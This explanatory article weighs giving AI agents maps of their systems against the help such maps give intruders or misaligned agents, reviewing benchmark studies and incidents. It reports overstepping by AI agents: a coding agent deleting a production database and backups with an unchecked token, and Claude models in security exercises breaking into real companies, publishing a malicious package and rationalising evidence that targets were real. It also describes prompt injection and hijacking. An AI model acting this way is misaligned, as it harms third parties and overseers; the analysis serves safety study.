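# Giving AI Agents Maps of Their Environment: Help With the Task and Help to an Intruder

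## What is an environment map?

An environment map is a stored description of the computer systems around an AI agent, which the agent can consult while it works. It may list the databases a company runs, show which programs rely on them, or record which account gives access to each one. Some maps are a page of text that a programmer wrote, and others are large graphs that software builds from a company's cloud accounts. Companies supply them so that agents spend less effort exploring the systems. But an intruder in the network wants the same information, and would otherwise have to gather it without the map.

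*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips the model with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent fixing a broken program reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks its next action, often for many rounds and with nobody watching each one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents pursue underspecified objectives. Someone states an aim, such as keeping a server running, and leaves the steps to the agent.

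Choosing the steps takes local knowledge, and an agent usually starts with very little. Its model has learned from text how databases work in general, but that text almost certainly didn't cover one firm's orders database, what the staff call it, or which program broke last spring when somebody moved it. Coding agents also begin every session without memory of the project, as Ghimire and Damian (2026) point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, whereas a human newcomer builds a picture over weeks of reading code and talking to colleagues. Some products give the agent a memory that lasts between sessions, and the notes saved there can grow into a map. Otherwise the agent has to explore afresh each time, or somebody has to give it a description.

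### Three kinds of map

A topology map shows which systems exist and which can connect to which. A dependency map shows which systems, or which pieces of code, rely on which others. A payroll server and an office printer, for example, may be able to exchange data over the same network, but each would still work without the other. A credential map shows which accounts, keys or tokens (strings of characters that programs present in place of passwords) give access to which systems. It may contain the secrets themselves or only their names. Most real environment maps mix the three, and few of their writers use these terms.

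For coding agents, an environment map is usually a repository instruction file, a plain text file stored with a project's code that the agent loads when it starts. AGENTS.md, an open format for such files, describes itself as a README for agents, after the file that introduces a project to human readers. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it. A large project can put a separate file in each of its parts, and the agent reads the nearest one. OpenAI's main repository had 88 at one count. The format has no required contents, and much of what people write in these files is instructions, such as how to run the tests, but *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 68.1% of agent context files describe the system's architecture.

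Ghimire and Damian distinguish two kinds of architectural statement in these files. A path claim gives the location of something, such as the folder that holds the database access code. A dependency rule specifies which parts of the program may use code from which other parts. In 3,602 files from 3,346 projects, they checked 41,090 path claims but only 184 dependency rules, so the files they studied contain far more information about locations than about allowed dependencies. Even those 184 rules don't amount to a dependency map, because the dependencies a rule allows can differ from those in the code.

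A map of a website can be a site graph, whose points are pages and the actions available on them. Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026), in *Environment Maps*, built one for a code-hosting site with 96 kinds of page and 491 actions. Larger companies keep service catalogues, which list every program they run, its owner and what it depends on. At Spotify, 800 teams manage tens of thousands of components through one, which is available to AI coding agents as well as staff. Before Spotify had the catalogue and the portal built around it, it had roughly a hundred separate internal tools, according to its 2026 engineering post *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*.

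Inventories and network diagrams predate their use by AI agents. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2025 with agencies from six other countries, covers the computers that run industrial machinery. It asks each operator for an asset inventory, meaning an organised and regularly updated list of systems, hardware and software, and for a record of what each asset depends on and what depends on it. Together these amount to a topology map and a dependency map. They are written for human engineers, but an operator could give them to an agent in the same format.

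Agents can also draw the map themselves, without an engineer choosing each entry. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent that investigates faults in customers' systems using a topology graph. Part of that graph comes from monitoring data, and AWS explains that the way resources behave can reveal a relationship between them. A user can ask in ordinary language which resources an alarm affects. According to AWS's *Learned Skills*, the agent also analyses the customer's cloud accounts and code repositories and writes up its findings, including an overview of the system, a diagram of how the services connect, the paths that important requests take, and a list matching each repository to its service.

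### Knowledge and access

The same product shows that a map can differ from an agent's permissions. AWS warns customers that the topology does not show everything the agent can access, and that only access policies can truly limit that access. A map can also show a system that the agent has no account for. Reach is a useful word for the set of systems that an agent or intruder could get to from its current position, whether or not it knows the way.

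The UK NCSC makes a similar distinction in its guidance on an operator's documents. It classes network diagrams, inventories and configuration files as design information, and credentials, encryption keys and lists of who may access what as identity and authorisation data. A map made only of design information shows an agent where things are, but adding working secrets also gives the agent access. An operator's full record can contain both kinds of information, along with much else, and the NCSC calls this collection "a high-value target for an attacker".

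A credential map that leaves out the passwords is a middle case. It can state that the reporting account opens the stock database, but a reader can't log in with that information alone. The agent may still need access, and a credential broker, a service that uses a secret on the agent's behalf, can provide it without showing the agent the password. The line between knowledge and access isn't always sharp. A private web link that opens a document for anyone who has it provides both the document's location and access to it.

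In security engineering, least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The UK NCSC also applies the rule to information, so that only people who need a document for their role may read it. Agents have made the rule harder to apply to information, because it is seldom obvious beforehand what an agent will need to read.

### Intruders, hijacked agents and misaligned agents

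Reconnaissance is how an intruder learns what systems exist and how they are arranged. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods, defines it as gathering information to plan future operations. Its list of what intruders gather includes network topology, credentials and "network trust dependencies". MITRE uses the last term for outside firms with a connection into the network, which are only part of what a dependency map covers. MITRE uses "reconnaissance" mainly for preparation, but the word also fits the exploring an intruder does after getting in.

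Exploring from inside accompanies lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others in the same network. The first machine an intruder enters is rarely the one they want. MITRE describes intruders searching the network for their target and then going through several systems and accounts to reach it, sometimes with legitimate credentials, which are harder to notice than an intruder's own tools. Defenders draw the possible routes as an attack graph, a diagram with systems or privileges as points and the steps between them as arrows.

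An outsider can also work through an agent that is already inside. In a prompt injection, the outsider plants text in something the agent reads, and the agent follows the instructions in that text. This is possible because the model receives the agent's instructions and the material it reads together. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes an agent combining its standing instructions, the user's request and outside information into a single prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text gets an agent that monitors the inbox to download malicious software. A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has turned to their own purposes, by prompt injection or any other method.

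A misaligned agent pursues aims its operators did not intend, with no outsider involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause restarts. NIST likewise lists uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives as a risk separate from attacks on the model. Google also uses "misalignment" for plain mistakes, such as emailing the wrong Mike. Mistakes are worth keeping separate because the agent that emailed the wrong Mike had the right aim, and a better map might have helped it tell the two apart, whereas better information does not correct an agent that pursues the wrong aim.

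An outsider who hijacks an agent that holds a map may get the benefit of reconnaissance that someone else has already done with the company's permission. A misaligned agent already has the map because its operators gave it one for its work, and a filter that catches planted text will not catch the agent. Google holds that the severity of a rogue action rises in direct proportion to the agent's capabilities, and that excessive permissions widen the damage. Its account does not list knowledge of the surroundings as a separate factor, and much of the dispute is about whether it should.

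### A company with eight systems

Fernley Tools is a fictional wholesaler with eight systems. Shop is the website where customers place orders. Orders, Stock and Customers are databases. Payroll pays the staff, Mail sends the company's email, and Backup keeps copies of other systems' data. Reports is a server that compares each day's orders with what is left in the warehouse and emails the managers a summary overnight.

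Twelve connections join the eight. Reports connects to Orders, Stock and Mail. Shop connects to Orders, Stock, Customers and Mail. Payroll connects to Mail, and Backup connects to Orders, Stock, Customers and Payroll.

One Monday the summary fails to arrive, and a manager asks an agent to fix it. The agent works on Reports, using an account that can also access the three systems Reports connects to. It can therefore reach four systems, provided the access controls on the other four work. The summary failed because a weekend update to Stock renamed a column that the report uses, but nobody at Fernley has worked that out yet.

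With no map, the agent has only the manager's request and whatever it can find on Reports. It can read the report's code, discover that the figures come from two databases, and test each in turn. A capable agent may well find the problem this way. It may also mistakenly rewrite the report to run without the stock figures.

If Fernley instead supplies a task map, which covers only the systems the task touches, the agent sees four systems and three connections. A note on the map says that the report needs Orders and Stock for its figures and Mail for delivery. The agent then has few places to look, and the map does not give it access to anything it could not already open.

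The full map covers all eight systems and twelve connections, and includes a working login for every system. For this fault, the four systems and nine connections it adds to the task map are clutter. They would matter if the fault had begun in Shop, for example because Shop had started writing orders in a new format. The task map leaves Shop out because whoever drew it had to guess which systems mattered before anyone knew what was wrong.

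| What the agent receives | Systems described | Connections described | Systems it can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Task map | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Full map with credentials | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Going from no map to the task map changes only what the agent knows, while going from the task map to the full map also changes what it can open. If the agent with the full map could do more harm, the cause might be the description, the logins, or both. Fernley could separate these effects by removing the logins from the full map, which would leave an agent that knows about eight systems but can open only four.

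Each added level of detail might raise both the chance that the agent repairs the report and the damage it could do if someone hijacked it or if it turned out to be misaligned. There is no reason to expect the two to rise together. More description doesn't reliably improve the agent's success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files, and found that the files raised costs with no statistically significant gain in tasks completed. Possible damage might stay flat until the logins are added and then jump, or it might rise with the description alone, if finding the way around is a large part of an intruder's difficulty. So for every level of detail, Fernley has to ask how much more often the agent will finish the job and how much more harm it could do.

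## How much does a map help an agent with its work?

Researchers measure a map's value by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the map, then comparing how many tasks the agent finishes and how much the work costs. The published comparisons use environments smaller than a whole company, such as a website, a code repository, or an online service with a planted fault. The results differ, and much of the difference seems to come from how easily the agent could have found the same information without the map.

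### Finding the way around websites

Feng and colleagues, who built the map of a code-hosting site, ran the most direct test. Each of their maps has four parts. Contexts are the kinds of page on a site, such as a search page or a project's front page. Actions are what a user can do on each page. Workflows are sequences of steps that people followed to complete a task. Tacit knowledge is what a regular user has picked up, for instance that "MR" stands for merge request, or that you filter a list of issues by clicking Filter, selecting Label and choosing a value.

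The maps come from recordings of people using the sites, and building one takes five stages. First, software turns each recording into a list of steps, and a language model names and describes each step. The second stage extracts the actions, including those for buttons and links that the model finds on the page but the person never touched. Third, the model merges actions that differ only in a value, so that clicking on John Smith becomes clicking on any customer's name. The fourth stage groups the actions by page, treating web addresses that differ only in an ID number as one kind of page, and the model writes down the site's terms and usual procedures. Finally, software joins the results from all of a site's recordings into one map and removes duplicates. Each map took 13 to 31 minutes to build and cost roughly $1 to $4.

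The test used WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites. Its 812 tasks cover an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a street map, and 48 of the tasks need more than one site. In the first condition, the agent saw only the task and the current page. In the second, it could also search the raw recordings. In the third, it had both the recordings and the maps, so the gain from the second condition to the third shows how much the maps added. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Much stronger models have followed, and they may need a map less or use one better.

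The agent completed 14.2% of the tasks without the recordings or the maps, 23.3% with the recordings alone, and 28.2% with both. The results varied widely by site.

| Site | Tasks | No map | Recordings | Recordings and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 187 | 15.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 11.5% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Code hosting | 180 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 22.8% |
| Street map | 109 | 32.1% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
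| Discussion forum | 106 | 13.2% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| Several sites | 48 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

(The percentages for the online shop come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.)

With the maps added, the agent completed 40 more tasks than with the recordings alone. Of those, 33 were on the code-hosting site and the shop's administration site, which both have many pages with many controls on each. On the forum, which has a simpler layout, nearly all of the gain came with access to the recordings, and on the street map site the map made no difference.

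The map was built from recordings of people doing 179 of the tasks, so it might simply give away the answers to those. But success also rose on the 633 tasks nobody had recorded, from 12.6% with neither recordings nor map to 23.1% with recordings and 26.9% with both. On the recorded tasks, the three figures were 19.6%, 24.0% and 33.0%. The map therefore added nine percentage points on recorded tasks and about four on the others.

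The agent also made more tool calls with the map, averaging 12.06 per task, compared with 1.15 with the recordings and 0.71 with no map. More than half of the calls with the map were for reading and searching files. The number of steps the agent took on the websites fell only from 20.0 to 18.5.

The comparison with no map is less secure than it looks, for two reasons. First, the agent completed 74 more tasks with recordings than with no map, but it opened files in only about 26 tasks (3.2%), so reading the recordings can't explain most of the gain. Second, the benchmark grades an agent from logs of its network traffic, and those logs exist for only 611 tasks in the no-map condition, compared with 811 in each of the others. If the missing tasks were counted as failures, the no-map success rate of 14.2% is too low, since 115 successes out of 611 would be 18.8%. The comparison between recordings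 and maps avoids both problems, because nearly all the logs exist and the agent consulted files in 92% of the map tasks. The success rate was 4.9 percentage points higher with maps than with recordings, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two results just overlap.

On the tasks that needed several sites, the agent completed 1 of 48 with no map and 0 of 48 with the maps. A difference of one task is too small to show that the maps did harm, but they clearly didn't help. Each map covers a single site, and none shows how work passes from one site to another. The fault at Fernley Tools also involved more than one system, since a change in a database on one server broke the report on another. Eight separate maps, one for each of Fernley's systems, would leave out that connection.

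### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent, by contrast, can usually open every file in the project, so a map of the code mostly repeats what the agent could read for itself. At most, the map saves the agent some searching.

The results for instruction files are consistent with this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* compared files written by developers with files generated by a language model. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bug reports from popular open-source projects, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the others. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Chance could explain any of these differences, but not the increase in cost with generated files, which was 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others.

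Many of the instruction files include an overview of the project, which is the part most like a map. A useful overview should help the agent get to the right place sooner, so the researchers counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. The instruction files did not meaningfully shorten that search for any of the four agents. The one running on GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its prompt.

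The same study has one result in the map's favour. When the researchers deleted the rest of the documentation from the less familiar projects, including the example code, and ran three of the agents again, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. A company whose staff have written down little of what they know about its systems may be closer to this case than to a popular open-source project with years of public documentation.

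Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, investigated why instruction files help so little. He ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for a total of 288 graded runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% with the file in its prompt. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri then read the near misses, which were runs that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built the entire optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. He found no failure that one more fact about the project would have fixed.

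Khatri calculates that a test this small would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so the pass rates can't rule out a useful gain. His reading of the failures is better evidence, although it covers only a handful of tasks.

### Graphs of code

An instruction file is usually a few hundred words of prose. A code graph is a more thorough dependency map, which software generally extracts from the code. The evidence that code graphs help agents is weaker in tests of changing a program than in tests of describing one.

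Graphs help most with questions about structure. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026), in *Repository Intelligence Graph*, put a graph of each project's components, tests and outside packages into the prompts of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Each agent answered thirty questions about each of eight projects. With the graph, accuracy rose by 12.2% relative to the same agent without it, and the time to answer fell by 53.9%. Accuracy rose by 17.7% in projects that mix programming languages and by 6.6% in the others. But a typical question asked which components a given one depends on, which the graph lists directly. Seven of the eight projects were also synthetic ones that the researchers built for the test.

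Even for answering questions about code, a graph may matter less than being able to explore the code. *FastCode* (2026) describes a question-answering system that uses a graph and a set of search tools. Removing the graph lowered its score by 0.83%, while removing the tools for exploring the code lowered it by 4.31%.

*Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that a two-level dependency graph improved the choice of which module to change by 4.4 to 12.0 percentage points at a single step. It argues that such gains multiply over the many steps of a task, but this claim is based on a calculation, and a test of another graph on whole tasks did not support it.

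Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They gave agents CodeGraph, a tool for looking up pieces of code and their dependencies, and had them fix real bugs. They tested Claude Code with one model and a simpler open-source agent with three, each on two sets of tasks, for eight settings in total. The success rate hardly changed in seven settings and rose by 5.3 points in the eighth, but the same agent and model lost 3.5 points on the other set of tasks. Cost rose by 8% to 28% in four settings, more than the variation between runs would explain, and did not reliably fall in any.

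Part of the cause was how the graph delivered its answers. Claude Code re-read code over 75% less often, which is the kind of waste a graph should reduce. But each answer from CodeGraph contained 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary search result. Claude Code also stopped handing searches to a cheaper helper model, so all the reading was done by its main model, which costs three times as much. In three of the other settings, the simpler agent queried the graph and then kept searching as before.

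A graph that delivers its information more efficiently can save money. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a repository graph with and without its dependency links and found that removing the links mainly raised the cost of running the agent, by nine cents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The extra cost that Hu and colleagues measured may therefore come more from CodeGraph and how agents used it than from dependency maps in general.

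A map did clearly raise the success rate on one task, setting up a project so that it runs, which is largely a matter of working out what depends on what. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) tested agents on 200 projects. With a dependency graph in its prompt, the open-source agent SWE-agent succeeded on 62.0% of them, up from 50.0%. Claude Code succeeded on 71.5% without the graph, so switching to Claude Code would have raised the success rate more than adding the graph did.

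### Diagnosing faults in running systems

Dependency maps should help more with diagnosing faults than with fixing bugs. Many online services consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. When one fails, the errors often appear first in the programs that rely on it, and no single folder of code shows the whole chain. The map is also fairly easy to supply. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes building one from configuration files and the live state of the system, and notes that commercial monitoring products from IBM, Dynatrace and Datadog draw such maps automatically.

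*GALA* (2026) comes closest to testing what the map contributes. Its system, GALA+, ranks the suspects by their measurements and by a score that combines records of requests with each program's position in the dependency graph. A language model then examines the leading suspects. If the evidence on a suspect is weak, the model examines its neighbours in the graph next. The researchers tested GALA+ on two existing collections of 90 planted faults each, from systems with 17 and 69 microservices. It put the faulty component first in 74.4% of cases on the smaller system and 73.3% on the larger.

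Without the score, accuracy fell to 35.6% on the smaller system but only to 68.9% on the larger one. Those figures overstate the map's contribution, because the score also measures how erratic each program's response times have become. The researchers also tested the score alone, and it was right 51.1% of the time on the smaller system and 50.0% on the larger. Leaving out how central a program is in the graph lowered those figures to 44.3% and 26.1%, while leaving out the response times lowered them to 18.2% and 9.1%. Position in the graph therefore added about 7 points on the smaller system and 24 on the larger, and fresh response-time measurements added more on both.

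*KRCA* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger service and a different kind of graph, one that links unusual measurements to one another as possible causes and effects. When the researchers removed the graph and gave the agents only the raw measurements, the agents made more things up and identified the cause less often.

Researchers disagree about how far a map should steer the investigation. In *PRAXIS* (2025), the model follows the service graph to a few suspect programs and then a code graph inside each one, so the available paths limit what it considers. The tests in *GALA* seem to support limiting the model this way. An agent that could move freely among the services, including from neighbour to neighbour, was right in 44.4% of cases on the smaller system and 24.4% on the larger. The researchers say this freedom let it drift away from plausible suspects. That agent and GALA+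 both ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

More recent models seem to use the freedom well. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 90 faults from eight public collections, giving every method the same inventory of components and the relations between them. Three simple set-ups, which let the model decide what to examine, named the right cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, averaged over three mid-priced 2026 models. Five published diagnosis agents that followed procedures fixed in advance did so in 16% to 53% of cases with the same models. One of those agents chose among set procedures, and if the one it chose had no step for reading logs, it never read them. In one case the deciding evidence was a log line showing that one program had refused another's requests.

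The experiment never removed the inventory, so it can't show how much the inventory helped. GALA+ was also not among the five agents, so we don't know whether a current model free to work as it chose would beat it. Even with a correct map, though, an agent can easily reach a wrong conclusion. Methods given the same map scored from 16% to 77%. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six models an explicit graph of the system in 48,000 simulated diagnoses and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure.

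### Keeping the network away from the language model

In all of these systems a language model reads the map, or part of it. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) argue in *SENTINEL-RL* that a model defending a network shouldn't have to. A mid-sized company's network can have tens of thousands of machines and more than a million connections a day. They argue that no model's prompt can hold all of that in enough detail to track an intruder, and that a model that runs out of room will guess. A wrong guess about which machine to disconnect could stop the business or leave the intruder inside.

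Their system keeps a graph of which machines and accounts log in to which others. When one machine makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds, a neural network compresses the part of the graph within two links of that machine into 64 numbers. A second program, which learned by trial and error on past data, uses those numbers to choose one of five actions. It can query the records of individual machines, search the company's directory of accounts, check reports of known threats, examine the firewall, or stop and give a verdict. It can't give a verdict until it has evidence from two sources. The system uses a language model only after the verdict, to write an explanation for the human analyst. A second language model checks that the evidence supports the decision, and a person has to approve any change to the network.

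Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested SENTINEL-RL on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a team of testers played intruders. On the last eight days, which were not used in training, 91% of what the system flagged was the testers' activity, and it caught 87% of that activity. The paper claims the best combined score of any comparable detector, but it reports 0.89 for SENTINEL-RL and 0.92 for an earlier system called LMDetect. SENTINEL-RL took under a fifth of a second to look up the graph and choose an action, and nearly four seconds to write the explanation.

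These figures show that a small trained program can handle the network's structure. The evaluation didn't test a language model making the choice, or any version without the graph, so the results don't establish that a language model would have done worse. The graph's size is also a weaker argument against using a language model than it first seems, because the trained program only uses the part of the network within two links. That part may often fit in a prompt, and Fernley's twelve connections would take only a few lines, but it could be too large if it passes through a central login server that nearly every machine uses.

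*A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes a fault-diagnosis system that also divides the work this way. Fixed procedures find the cause on a live graph and a language model only explains it, so the agent that talks to people doesn't need to hold the full map.

### Which details were worth including

Some of the most useful details were warnings and names that an agent would not think to look for. The instruction file for one of Khatri's three projects includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it ran the full suite 2.44 times and finished in about 23% less time. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents used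 the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

Agents follow instructions even when doing so is wasteful. When the researchers deleted the advice on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on one set of tasks and 21% on the other, with no significant change in success. Deleting the overviews did not significantly affect success or cost.

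Mapping dependencies helped mainly in running systems, where the level of detail mattered. *KRCA* normally traces a fault through the particular requests that one program makes of another. When the researchers replaced those with a coarser map showing only which programs depend on which, the system got worse at finding the faulty program. The coarse map brought in every program further down the chain, most of which had nothing to do with the fault. For Fernley, this suggests that a note that the report reads stock levels from a particular table would help more than a line between Reports and Stock.

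In tests by Hu and colleagues, the largest savings came from seven general rules they wrote for how an agent should work, rather than from a map. The rules included stating a hypothesis before searching and rerunning a test only when there is a reason to. They cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of the eight settings.

None of these tests isolates the effect of a credential map. The maps that Feng and colleagues built don't cover accounts or keys. Khatri left out every task that needed credentials for an outside service. In the fault-diagnosis comparison by Bi and colleagues, the agents worked on recorded data and had no systems to log in to. SENTINEL-RL's graph of logins comes closest, since it shows which accounts have logged in to which machines, but there is no result without the graph for comparison. So there is some reason to think that a note on where the report gets its figures would help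 an agent at Fernley find the renamed column, but nobody has measured whether adding the eight logins would help it repair more reports.

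## What goes wrong when the map is missing or false?

An agent that doesn't know what else depends on the thing it is changing can do damage, even with no intruder and no aim of its own. Suppose the agent at Fernley has the task map and finds the renamed column in Stock. The quickest repair is to change the name back. The report then works, but Shop reads the same column, and if the weekend update had already switched Shop to the new name, the website stops taking orders. The full map would have shown that Shop connects to Stock. Preventing this kind of damage is the safety case for maps, and it is a reason to tell agents more.

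Fernley could also prevent this accident by narrowing access. The report only reads stock levels, so Fernley could give its account permission to read Stock but not to change it. The agent would then have to correct the report's code or ask someone to rename the column, and Shop would be safe even if the agent never learned that it exists. A real accident is therefore not good evidence for maps if narrower access would have prevented it just as well.

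### A token that opened more than its owner knew

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Techzine, it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to solve it without asking anyone. It used a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains, but Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, also accepted the token for deleting stored data. One request removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

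Jer Crane, the company's founder, then asked the agent to explain itself. Pignati reports in *The 9-Second Post-Mortem* that the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked what the token allowed. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. A credential map with a correct entry for that token might well have prevented the deletion.

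But nobody at PocketOS could have written the entry. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could delete. The fact about the backups was easier to find. Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the data, and warned in a sentence of its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them too.

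If PocketOS had known about the token, it would presumably have removed it, and the agent's guess would not have mattered. Nor would the guess have mattered if the token had been limited to domains, and the token would still have done the job PocketOS created it for. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production, while in Crane's account the access came with a token whose power nobody had recognised. In either case, narrower access is the more dependable remedy.

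### A missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected the computer's system-wide environment variables, which programs use to pass settings, often including passwords, and exposed live passwords and tokens for a personnel system. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

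A map looks more useful here than at PocketOS. One line giving the file's location would have removed the assistant's reason to search, and developers already write thousands of such path claims in instruction files. But the line would not have stopped the assistant from reading whole files. If a file contains both a setting the agent needs and a password it doesn't, an accurate path takes the agent straight to the password. In Udinmwen's account, agents also ignored past warnings, which makes it harder to rely on another line of text.

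The software company Docker points out that coding agents often have permission to read anything the developer can read. Keeping live passwords off the developer's machine, or behind a credential broker, would have protected them whether or not the assistant found its file.

### What Anthropic told its models

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic. On 30 July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

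All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. That amounts to a very small topology map, and it was wrong. The companies were simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected to the real internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag.

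Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, intended for the fictional company, on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's systems. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and ended up in a third party's machine.

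Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. On that account, the models had a false description of their surroundings and acted reasonably on it. If so, the incidents would strongly support the safety case, since a true description would have led to different behaviour. But in September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this reading and wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

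One reason for the change is that Mythos 5 had the evidence it needed. Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and would not be acceptable, then concluded that the internet around it was probably simulated.

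A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is further evidence that the false prompt doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for the test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Whether true information would have stopped them

To test the effect of better information, Anthropic researchers edited what the models had read in the recorded runs, restarted the models from points partway through, and counted how often they carried on.

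More information about the target barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against the company, which it had already recognised as real. It did so in about 69% of the unedited reruns and in about 67% when researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old. Information about permission had a much larger effect. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack whatever it could reach from the exercise, so a better topology map would not have corrected its main mistake.

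Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When the model was about to commit to uploading the package, researchers added hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time, but in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

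The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a boundary stated only at the start, as in an instruction file, might have had much less effect by the time it was needed.

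These edits came after the models had already begun a course of action, so they can't show what an accurate prompt would have done from the start. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later simulations cast some doubt on that. In one, the only way to get the flag lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably inflated, because the software running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour and because models that dismissed their surroundings as fake were correct. Even so, stating the scope often didn't keep the models within it when the task was otherwise impossible.

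Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet. The exercises were meant to run offline, so closing the connection would not have impaired them. As at PocketOS, the people in charge had the same false picture as the agent, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew the connection was open. They could have corrected the prompt only after discovering the connection, and then they would surely have closed it. They could, however, have written down the scope of the exercise without knowing that anything was wrong.

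### How maps go out of date

The internal research model's prompt was wrong about the internet from the start, but the target existed when the run began. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down while the model was still working. The model kept looking for the machine. It tested whether the internet was real, decided that it was inside a sealed copy, and mistook nearby machines for other competitors' targets. A note giving the shutdown time would have explained why the target disappeared.

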